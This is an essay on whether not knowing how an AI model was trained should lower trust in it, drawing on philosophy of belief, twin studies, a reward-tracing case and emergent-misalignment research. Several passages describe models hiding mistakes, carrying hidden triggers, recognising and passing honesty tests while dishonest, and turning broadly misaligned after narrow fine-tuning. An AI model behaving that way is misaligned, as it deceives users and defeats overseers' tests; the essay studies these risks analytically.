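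Bonezzi's team thinks people assume that experts make decisions much as they themselves would. Their evidence is that participants who first thought about how they differed from a radiologist claimed less understanding of the radiologist, whereas thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. But people can misunderstand how someone thinks and still predict their decisions well. The shop owner may be quite wrong about how her bookkeeper decides which invoices to query, and still be right that he will query one for a second company car. Young also suggests a sensible reason for trusting judges without hearing how they think, which is that a long and competitive career implies sound judgement. Young adds that a solid record of good decisions could be a similar reason to trust an algorithm.

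### Trust without transparency

If people reasonably trust one another without seeing how each other's minds work, something else must justify that trust, and it might justify trusting a model too. Durán and Formanek developed this idea in 2018 as computational reliabilism. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands that process. For example, most of us don't know how we recognise faces, but we are justified in believing that the woman at the door is our sister.

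Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, treat computational reliabilism as the main rival to transparency. On this view people accept that the system is opaque and look for indicators that it is reliable, which fall into three groups:

- the system's technical robustness, which the shop owner might judge by giving a bookkeeping model smudged receipts and duplicate invoices;
- its compatibility with computer-based scientific practice, which for her might mean that the model's methods agree with established ways of detecting errors in accounts;
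- the social construction of scientific beliefs, or how a community of experts comes to accept a result, as when auditors examine the model's work, argue about it and eventually agree that it is sound.

An expert can assess all of these without following the computation. Durán and Pozzi also argue that transparency alone is not enough. If a second program explains the model's decisions, somebody has to check that the explanation is faithful, perhaps with a third program that also needs checking. The chain can end only with something people can inspect directly or a program they accept as reliable. Durán and Pozzi consider a long chain of explainers useless in practice, and anyone who accepts a program without inspecting it needs a reason to think it reliable.

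Indicators of reliability can also be false. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very probably trusted her. Even accuracy may not be enough. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95% accuracy, and point out that a judge who sentenced people based on the curve of their noses would violate their rights. An indicator is also evidence only of the conduct it measures. A million correctly read receipts show that a model can read receipts, but the shop owner would need other indicators of whether it would admit a mistake that nobody else had noticed.

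### Whether human opacity is safer

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that AI systems can be as transparent as people, but argues that they are opaque in a more dangerous way. No human official, however inscrutable, will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some writers on AI risk fear that an AI system might do so as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. Hill also expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an AI system may invent new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them. If it can also give plausible reasons for its decisions, the problem will be harder to spot.

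Hill describes human opacity as stable, uniform and safe. The hidden processes in people evolved slowly in similar environments and vary little from person to person, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill therefore sees no double standard in trusting people but not AI systems. He argues that we should not entrust decisions to new kinds of human either, if they varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems and might be as indifferent to everyone else.

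This reply depends on facts that could change, as Hill acknowledges. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had watched it long enough to predict it as well as they predict each other, the relevant difference might disappear. Better research could provide some of that predictability even if models remained varied, just as vets can treat many species. Uniformity alone would not be enough, and could even make things worse, because a flaw in a model that every shop uses could harm all of them in the same week, whereas a dishonest bookkeeper harms only one. Hill may also overrate the safety of people. They don't have goals as strange as turning the universe into paper clips, but some do embezzle, which is why the shop owner checks one entry in fifty. With people, she has the advantage of knowing roughly what embezzlement looks like.

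Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identify two situations in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. One arises when the design is at fault. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a broken sensor sent false readings to the software that adjusted the aircraft's angle. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. That would not help anyone prevent another crash, because it leaves out the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. But software is much easier to examine and change than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this makes us more responsible for what software does.

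In the other situation, an algorithm has no reasons that anyone can put into words. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may combine pixel colours arithmetically in ways that match no human concept. Another program can supply an approximate explanation, but nobody can confirm that the explanation matches what the network computes. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people have to examine the network's design until better methods exist.

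Better methods would therefore remove the case for a higher standard in this second situation. They would strengthen the case based on design faults, because engineers who can find a fault have less excuse for not looking. Making models more uniform would affect neither case. Language models will give a reason in ordinary words for almost anything they do, but the shop owner can't tell from the fluency of an explanation whether it is the true one.

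The philosopher Uwe Peters denies that people and algorithms are equally opaque. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they commit themselves to acting on it in future, and others hold them to it. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires somebody with less, she can expect her colleagues to complain. So she tends to make later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if something else led to the original decision. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Peters points out that in follow-up studies of choice blindness, people kept choosing the face they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment on political opinions, many participants still held the switched opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

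The algorithms Peters has in mind work in pairs, with one program making decisions and another explaining them. The explaining program has no influence over the first. If it reports that a prisoner was rated likely to reoffend because of his age, when the first program actually used his ethnicity, the explaining program will keep making that mistake until a programmer corrects it. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. Mindshaping also makes the recruiter more predictable only from then on, so the first applicant still doesn't know why she was turned down.

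Greater uniformity would not answer Peters, since a thousand identical systems could all give reasons that had no effect on their later decisions. More research could reveal the problem without fixing it. A different design might fix it, and language models already differ from the paired programs. The same language model makes the decision and explains it, and the explanation stays in the conversation, where it can influence later answers. A new conversation normally starts without it unless the system has memory. The shop owner could keep a file of the model's reasons and include it each time, which would give her part of what she gets from a bookkeeper who remembers what he told her last month. She would still have to check that the model followed it.

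### From single decisions to origins

Most of this literature is about opacity of reasons, such as why a judge refused bail or why a bank's software refused a loan, so it can't simply be applied to opacity of origins. Zerilli and colleagues excuse people from describing their brains because people can instead offer reasons, which others can judge on their merits. There is no such substitute for a missing history. If a bookkeeper says he put a bill under travel because he was in Leeds that day, the owner can check this against the receipt. If he says he is honest because his grandmother was strict, that may be true of his upbringing, but it doesn't show that he is honest. The experiments also studied only particular choices and reactions. People who can't say why they picked a pair of stockings a minute ago probably don't know where their honesty came from, but none of these experiments tested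 that.

Origins come into the debate in other ways. Hill thinks human opacity is uniform because people share an evolutionary history. Peters argues that doctors' snap judgements often began as explicit rules, learned in training and practised until automatic, so even their hidden thinking comes from reasons that other doctors had examined. Peters contrasts this with machine learning, in which a system finds its own patterns in data. The contrast is weaker for language models that developers have fine-tuned on people's corrections. Even Zerilli and colleagues think checking that a system has the right qualifications and "pedigree" may be enough for low-stakes uses.

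Anyone arguing that unknown origins are no more of a problem in models than in people would first have to show that human dispositions are about as hard to trace as those of models. Twin studies and attempts to predict how people's lives turn out are better evidence on this than choices between stockings. They would also have to explain what makes it reasonable to trust people whose histories we don't know, and show that models can have it too. If trust is reasonable because of indicators of reliability, a model can have those, provided that they cover the conduct in question. If it is reasonable because we know how similar people usually behave, we would also need a group of similar models whose behaviour we know equally well.

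## The case that origins matter only as evidence

An unknown origin may not be a reason for distrust in itself, but it may still be worth asking about. On this view, a bookkeeper's childhood matters to his employer only if something in it makes him more likely to steal. The same goes for a model's training. The most careful arguments for this view come from philosophers who address a slightly different question, whether people should keep believing something once they notice how they came to believe it.

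### Cohen's worry about Oxford

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. He recalled in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures, that Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts to someone from Montreal. Oxford taught him to distinguish analytic statements, which are true purely because of what their words mean, from synthetic ones, which are true for some more substantial reason. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is. Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and decided that they failed.

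Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine, and Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. In some sense, he thought, he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. That disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen saw the same problem in religion and politics. Suppose identical twins grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would almost certainly have her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round can dismiss a similar thought about flat-earthers because he has better evidence than they do, but neither twin can say the same about her sister. Cohen argued that it is irrational to prefer a belief to its rival if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds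 are better than the other side's, and that many people hold beliefs from their upbringing in this way. But he did not normally think of such people as irrational, and he was not sure that his argument was sound.

A similar argument about character would imply that hardly anyone is trustworthy. The bookkeeper might well have become a thief if a crooked uncle had raised him, but so might many honest people, and the shop owner can't infer from this whether he will pay her suppliers. She needs a way to tell which influences should worry her.

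### Possible error and probable error

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes a way to do this for beliefs. An irrelevant influence is anything that has affected a belief without bearing on whether it is true. In her main example, Primed, you take part in an experiment where you watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. You find the data convincing and buy your grandmother a puppy on the way home. The experimenters then email you that they put subliminal cues in the video for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues came to believe what they suggested. They cannot tell you which half you were in.

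You cannot dismiss this by arguing that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the lucky half. Yet the experimenter may reasonably ignore the possibility that somebody primed her too. Vavova explains that the experimenter knows only that she could have been primed, just as she could be adopted, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were primed. Vavova makes the same point with a friend who remarks that you might both be brains in vats. The remark should trouble you much more if the friend adds that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one.

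Vavova's answer is the Good Independent Reason Principle: if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must adjust your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. "Independent" means that the reason does not rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being irrational or unreliable as well as being wrong. The size of the adjustment depends on the details. For example, a 70% chance that someone had primed you calls for a larger adjustment than a 30% chance.

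On this principle, Cohen should probably have lost some confidence. Leaving aside his view of the distinction, he thought Harvard was as good a place as Oxford to learn philosophy. But if there is a fact of the matter, one of them was misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova suggests he could have worried less if Quine had been irresistibly charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, because he could then have suspected Harvard's students of following their teacher more blindly.

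Vavova rejects a stricter rule, under which you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are not mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set aside everything they believed and would have nothing left to check those beliefs with.

Some evidence falls between a bare possibility and a clear probability. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) imagines a researcher, Jane, who spends two months in a library and concludes that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. Jane then hears that someone has put forged documents in one of the city's more than eight hundred libraries. Yarandi thinks this gives her a reason to phone the library she used, but not to give up her conclusion. She should give it up if the library tells her that forgeries had replaced over 90%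 of its historical documents before she started. Yarandi considers the call commendable but not obligatory, though Jane's job might require it. A shop owner who heard that one college had sold fake bookkeeping certificates would be in much the same position, except that her own money would be at stake.

Ordinary people also seem to distinguish between kinds of origin. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo report five experiments in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*. In the first, 173 adults read about Michael, who learns that a brain region was active while he stated a belief, such as that God exists. When Michael also read that activity in this region usually goes with false beliefs, participants thought he should become less confident. When he read only that it goes with religious beliefs, they thought he should become more confident, so a causal explanation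 alone did not count against the belief. In later experiments, participants took an explanation to support a belief if it described a brain mechanism doing what it had evolved to do, but not if the mechanism was working abnormally. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people treat normality as a sign of reliability. This shortcut is hard to apply to a language model, because there is no settled idea of what normal development would be for one.

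### Disagreement and indoctrination

Roger White thinks Cohen's real trouble was that clever, well-informed philosophers disagreed with him, and that the story of how he came to his belief adds nothing. White considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students but would have produced followers of Quine if it had. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the best explanations of this worry lead back to disagreement. Vavova replies that origins can be troubling even when everyone agrees, for example because a dictator has brainwashed the whole population.

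If White is right, origins have even less to do with trusting a bookkeeper, because a tendency to report discrepancies is not an opinion that somebody else could dispute. The nearest equivalent would be a disagreement about the bookkeeper, for instance between two former employers, and the shop owner could weigh what they told her without asking about his childhood.

DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, think that explanations of this sort are too general. People who say "you only believe that because of how you were raised" often mean that someone has indoctrinated you. Their example is Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. He had once been interested in the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, until his teachers at the seminary rebuked him for it. DiPaolo and Simpson list five practices typical of indoctrination:

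- discouraging critical questions;
- presenting belief as loyalty to a group;
- teaching students to believe allies and distrust opponents;
- attaching pride to belief and shame to doubt;
- repeating the message far more than teaching requires.

DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, as people actually practise it, produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even devout Christians should accept this, since they will think that most indoctrination instils some other creed. People who discover that they were indoctrinated should therefore react somewhat like a reader who learns that a headline they believed came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, although DiPaolo and Simpson presume that indoctrination is less misleading than *The Onion*.

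DiPaolo and Simpson's argument depends on rival communities teaching creeds that cannot all be true. Training a model resembles that teaching in its enormous amount of repetition and in its scores, which have something in common with praise and shame. But different families can teach their children honesty, as different companies can train their models for it, and all of them may succeed. A grandmother who relied on shame and repetition may have raised a very honest bookkeeper. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a model's opinions, such as a high opinion of its developer's products, than to doubt that it will report a missing payment.

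### From one's own beliefs to another agent's conduct

All these authors write about people's confidence in their own beliefs. Cohen wonders whether he can keep his beliefs, Vavova's principle is about how sure you should be that you are right, and DiPaolo and Simpson deal only with challenges that one person makes to another's beliefs. The shop owner is asking about someone else's conduct. Vavova's principle can be extended to cover most of her case.

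Because a disposition cannot be false, the concern about its origins has to be bad conduct rather than error. An influence is worrying if it makes someone more likely to have dispositions that lead to stealing or hiding mistakes. This is a small change from the case of beliefs, because in both cases the question is how often a process turns out badly.

The requirement of independence also applies to the bookkeeper and to AI models. The owner cannot settle a doubt about the bookkeeper's honesty by asking him whether he is honest, and a model's assurances are no better. In one respect, the owner is better placed than the participant in Vavova's experiment. Whatever happened to the bookkeeper did not affect her judgement, so she can use it to check his ledgers. The participant has to reassess the data with the same mind that the video may have affected, and DiPaolo and Simpson point out that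 the most effective indoctrination hides its own traces, so its victims may look for it and find nothing.

The difference between possible and probable influences also matters. Someone could have trained a business owner's AI model to skim a little from every hundredth invoice, just as someone could have hypnotised her bookkeeper to do the same. Neither possibility alone should reduce her trust much. But if she downloaded her copy of the model last month, and the developer announces that half of that month's copies came from a file an intruder had altered, she should stop using it for her accounts, even if it has made no mistakes so far.

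The extension fails for the shop owner's starting level of confidence. Vavova's principle is about changing confidence you already have, and Vavova rejects the stricter rule because it would leave you with no beliefs to reason from. The shop owner doesn't face that problem, because she can insist on positive evidence of honesty before she hands over the accounts and keep all her other beliefs while she judges it. So the fact that nobody has shown that a model's training went wrong is no reason to trust the model. What she learns about a model's origins should change her confidence in it, but her initial confidence needs a different basis.

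Trusting someone is also partly a decision, and it depends on what is at stake. The owner might let someone with a 1% chance of being dishonest handle the petty cash but not the staff pension fund.

### How an unknown origin changes the sums

A made-up example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose honest candidates pass an honesty test 90% of the time, because they occasionally slip up, and dishonest ones pass 50% of the time.

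In a group of 10,000 candidates of whom 1% are dishonest, 50 of the 100 dishonest candidates and 8,910 of the 9,900 honest ones pass the test, so about 0.6% of those who pass are dishonest. In a group of the same size of whom 30% are dishonest, 1,500 of the 3,000 dishonest candidates and 6,300 of the 7,000 honest ones pass, so about 19% of those who pass are dishonest. The owner could reasonably hire a candidate who passes from the first group but not from the second, even though the test is the same.

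She could also test the candidate again. Each further pass multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 50/90 if the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make an honest or a dishonest candidate any more likely to pass the next. Starting from a 30% chance of dishonesty, or odds of 3 to 7, it takes seven further passes to bring the chance below 1%.

| Passes | Starting at 1% | Starting at 15.5% | Starting at 30% |
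|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 9.2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.96% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The middle column shows the effect of an unknown origin. Suppose there are two ways to train a bookkeeping model, and one produces dishonest models 1% of the time, the other 30%. If the owner knows her model was trained the better way, she starts with a 1% probability that it is dishonest. If she doesn't know which way it was trained and thinks the two equally likely, she starts at the average, 15.5%, and needs five passes to get below 1%.

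Her ignorance has widened the range of dishonesty rates she has to take seriously, without making the model any worse. Since 1% is already close to zero, the range can widen almost only upwards. She can start with a lower estimate for human bookkeepers because she has known many of them and can rule out a rate of 30%.

Finding out how the model was trained could also make her trust it less. The record would move her estimate either down to 1% or up to 30%, and before she reads it she has no reason to expect one more than the other. She would, however, learn how much testing the model needs. Seven passes from a start of 30% leave her about as confident as one pass from a start of 1%, so in this example she needs six extra tests if the record is missing. This is what we would expect if origins matter only as evidence, because other evidence can then replace them.

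The replacement works only if the tests are independent, which they are not if they share a flaw. Suppose half the dishonest candidates always recognise this kind of test and pass it, while the other half never recognise it and always fail. The first pass still lowers the chance of dishonesty from 30% to 19%, but any dishonest candidate who passes once will pass every later test. Honest candidates, who fail at random one time in ten, have only a 48% chance of passing all seven tests, against 50% for dishonest ones. A perfect score therefore leaves the chance of dishonesty at about 31%, slightly above the original 30%. A perfect score on another fifty tests of the same kind would raise it further. The owner needs at least one test that the dishonest candidates cannot recognise.

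### What employers do when they cannot see a record

"Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They are meant partly to reduce unemployment among black men, who disproportionately have records. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested what happens when employers lose this information. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the policies took effect, varying the applicants' apparent race (black or white) and whether they had a record.

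Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. At these employers, white applicants initially received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After ban-the-box policies removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record guessed from his race, and overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, their research brief on the same experiment, describes reduced opportunities for black men without records as an unintended consequence.

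A callback does not always lead to a job, and economists have disagreed about the policies' overall effect. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that Shoag and Veuger found gains for low-skilled African American workers, while Jennifer Doleac found that black and Hispanic men without college degrees became significantly less likely to be employed.

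The field experiment still shows how people may react to a hidden history. Employers who couldn't see applicants' records seem to have fallen back on an impression of the group, and the impression was wrong. This hurt applicants with clean records, which could no longer set them apart. Judging a man by his race would wrong him even if the employer had the averages right, and misjudging a model does no comparable wrong. But a shop owner who knows nothing about how her model was trained will also fall back on some impression of "AI", perhaps from the news or from a chatbot that once gave her bad advice. Her estimate of 30% could be as badly founded as the employers' guesses, and so could a more reassuring estimate of 1%.

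### Histories that seem to disqualify in themselves

Some histories seem to disqualify an agent no matter how well it behaves, and if they do, origins matter as more than evidence. Philosophers have explored this idea through stories about manipulation. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) describes an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become that way. One night, manipulators give her a ruthless killer's values without her consent, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele thinks she is not morally responsible for what she does. On his account, people are not responsible for an action if recent manipulation radically replaced values they had held for years and were responsible for having, and the new values leave them no real chance of acting on the old ones.

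John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also require that people have made the mental processes behind their actions their own, which would rule out values acquired overnight. People make these processes their own by coming to see themselves, on appropriate evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment.

Harry Frankfurt holds instead that if a man wholeheartedly does what he wants, and the desire fits in with the rest of his psychology, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) defends a similar position using another of Mele's characters, Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks blame is a response to ill will, which Beth shows if she maliciously injures someone. Her victim can recognise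 that ill will without knowing anything about her past.

This dispute is about responsibility (whether someone deserves praise or blame for what they do), but the shop owner is asking about reliability (how someone will behave). One of Mele's examples shows the difference. Mike is a little rascal until manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a much nicer boy, and in the morning he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike any credit for this. But if the new values last, the playmate is as safe with Mike as with a boy who has always been kind.

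Learning where someone's dispositions came from can also soften blame without increasing trust. Talbert cites the philosopher Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, a murderer who had suffered terrible abuse as a child. People who learn about that childhood often find it harder to condemn him without reservation, but it gives them no reason to feel safer around him.

If a surgeon had implanted the bookkeeper's honesty last week, the owner might admire him less but still let him pay her suppliers. She would want evidence that the change was permanent, and his earlier good references would no longer help, because he earned them when he had different values. The same would be true of a model that its developer had retrained overnight. In both cases the history matters to her as evidence of future conduct.

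Even philosophers who think history matters to responsibility might not disqualify a trained model. Mele's condition concerns people who had long-standing values before they were manipulated, and a newly trained model had none. It looks more like an "instant agent", an imaginary being who comes into existence with a full set of values, and Mele is agnostic about whether such a being could be responsible for its first actions. McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, suggests that small children do not need the right history, since their first values are a matter of "dumb luck" wherever they come from. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer accepts that someone can be responsible even if another being intentionally determined their whole life, provided the design happened only at the beginning, but not if the manipulation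 is direct and immediate. A developer's training before release is closer to design at the beginning, while an intruder's later tampering with the weights is closer to direct manipulation.

Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill that is the agent's own may call the bookkeeper with the implant reliable rather than trustworthy, but the owner should check the same number of entries either way.

### When the shaper's aims are hidden

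A harder problem remains if nobody knows why the manipulators changed Mike. They may have wanted a quieter neighbourhood, or they may have made him kind only until they gave a signal, so that he would be invited into a house they planned to burgle. In the second case, the playmate's parents could watch him for a month and see nothing wrong.

The bookkeeper's grandmother had aims for him too, but she could not build in an exception for invoices over £10,000 or foresee how an employer would check his work thirty years later. People who train a model have more control. They can find out what tests it is likely to face, train it on similar ones, and reward it for passing.

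Hidden aims may therefore raise the shop owner's initial estimate of the chance that a model is dishonest, and they may also make a dishonest model better at passing tests. If dishonest candidates in the earlier example passed 90% of the time, as honest ones do, her estimate would stay at 30% however many tests the model passed. She would need a test that the shaper could not have prepared for, or good evidence of who shaped the model and what they wanted from it. The model's history still matters only as evidence, since the same history would be harmless if she knew that the aims were good, but ordinary testing cannot replace that evidence.

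Vavova's distinction applies here as well. Almost any model could have a hidden purpose, so that possibility alone does not make one probable or count against this model in particular. The owner should worry more if the file came from an unknown website, or if someone is offering an expensive service for free and cannot explain why. A developer's refusal to discuss the model's training is harder to interpret, because it is evidence of bad aims only to the extent that developers with bad aims refuse more often than others. If nearly every developer keeps quiet to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits, she learns little from this one's silence and is left with the wide range she started with.

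## How far dispositions can be traced, in people and in models

If origins matter as evidence, the shop owner needs to know how much evidence exists. Nobody recorded most of her bookkeeper's childhood, while her model's training history is probably stored on a developer's servers. But a history is useful to her only if somebody can use it to explain the bookkeeper's or the model's behavior.

### What twin studies divide up

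Nobody can raise the same child twice, so researchers have relied on twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, the standard method credits the extra resemblance to genes. It then divides the differences between people into three parts:

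- heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)
- shared environment = correlation between identical twins − heritability
- non-shared environment = 1 − correlation between identical twins

Suppose that scores on an honesty questionnaire correlated at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Genes would then account for 40% of the differences in scores. The shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children in one family alike, would account for 5%. The other 55% would come from whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ, including errors in the questionnaire.

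*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits* (Polderman et al., 2015) pooled fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of whom appeared in several studies. On average, genes accounted for 49% of the differences between people and the shared environment for 17%, leaving about a third that neither explained. The average mixes bodily traits with mental ones, so it doesn't show how heritable honesty is.

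These percentages also describe differences within a population, so they do not mean that half of the bookkeeper's honesty came from his parents' genes, just as nobody could say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The method assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer noted that the specific differences researchers had measured between siblings' experiences, such as how their parents treated them or who their friends were, explained very little of why siblings turn out differently. He thought the most likely reason was that the non-shared environment is mostly a long series of small events whose effects depend on the child and on everything that happened before. Psychologists have called this possibility the "gloomy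 prospect". For example, a frightening encounter with the police might make one nineteen-year-old scrupulous and another resentful. A study that averaged over thousands of teenagers might find no effect, even though both effects were real.

If Turkheimer is right, even a complete diary of the bookkeeper's childhood would not show where his honesty came from, because no general rule would connect the events in it to how he turned out. But part of the unexplained variation is only measurement error, so the share that can't be traced is smaller than it looks.

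### Predicting lives from childhood records

The Fragile Families Challenge came close to testing how useful such a diary would be. It used a study that followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents, with interviews at birth and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen. Salganik and colleagues gave researchers the data up to age nine on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables, along with some of the results at age fifteen (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The researchers had to predict the remaining results, and 160 teams submitted predictions of six outcomes.

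The organisers scored each prediction on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship. They were only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: eviction, a parent's layoff, a parent's job training, and the child's "grit", or perseverance. A simple model using four variables an expert had picked did almost as well as the best entries.

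Most of these are life outcomes, which depend on landlords and employers as well as on the family, so they are poor evidence about character. Grit, the closest to a disposition, was among the hardest to predict, but the measure came from a few questions that the children answered about themselves. Predicting is also harder than tracing, since a historian can often explain a bankruptcy that nobody could have forecast. Still, the Challenge suggests that more information about the bookkeeper's early years would improve the owner's guess about him only a little.

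### Where the goblins came from

Developers can sometimes trace a model's dispositions much further than a person's. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a harmless habit to its source. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

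GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures much more often, and this time the company found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On those figures, goblins came up nearly eighty times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

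The instructions explained part of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same tasks that did not. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

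This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins to users who had never chosen Nerdy. The investigators tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both. The reward applied only with the instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the cases where it was rewarded. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs helped it spread. Some rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became examples for fine-tuning, which would have made the model mention goblins more often in its next round of answers. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

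OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its fondness for goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress the goblin references.

The account is convincing because each step narrowed the search, although OpenAI does not report training a second model without the reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. The investigators also had an easy target, since they could count mentions of goblins. If a reward had made a bookkeeping model slightly more likely to hide its mistakes, there would have been no word to search for, and perhaps no complaints from users. Nobody outside the company could have done this work, because it depended on the training outputs and their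 scores.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

The goblin habit at least resembled what the reward had encouraged, but in emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task produces bad behavior that has little to do with the task. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

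Betley and colleagues used only 6,000 training examples of flawed code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misconduct disappeared. The misconduct therefore depended largely on what the surrounding request implied about whoever wrote the code, which an auditor who read only the code would have missed.

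Later studies have produced the effect with bad advice and even with examples that each look harmless, such as statements of aesthetic preference. Researchers disagree about why it happens. According to Domingues and colleagues, some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model, some emphasise the intent implied by the data, and others point to properties of the training process. The explanations rest on different models, data and code, so researchers cannot yet test them against one another. Domingues and colleagues built a common benchmark to make that possible. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways.

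Nadaf looked for a latent character in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before giving it any bad data. He had the model read the same text twice, once after being told the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told the speaker was carefully cautious, and recorded how its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) differed. A very similar pattern appeared across four unrelated topics. When he removed that pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of equal size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

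This evidence suggests that fine-tuning on the bad data brought out something the model already had. The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this: the researchers used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave afterwards. A developer who traced the misconduct to 6,000 pieces of code would have found the trigger, but would still have to explain where the latent character came from. Nadaf doesn't settle that question, because his model had already been through several stages of training and the character could have come from any of them.

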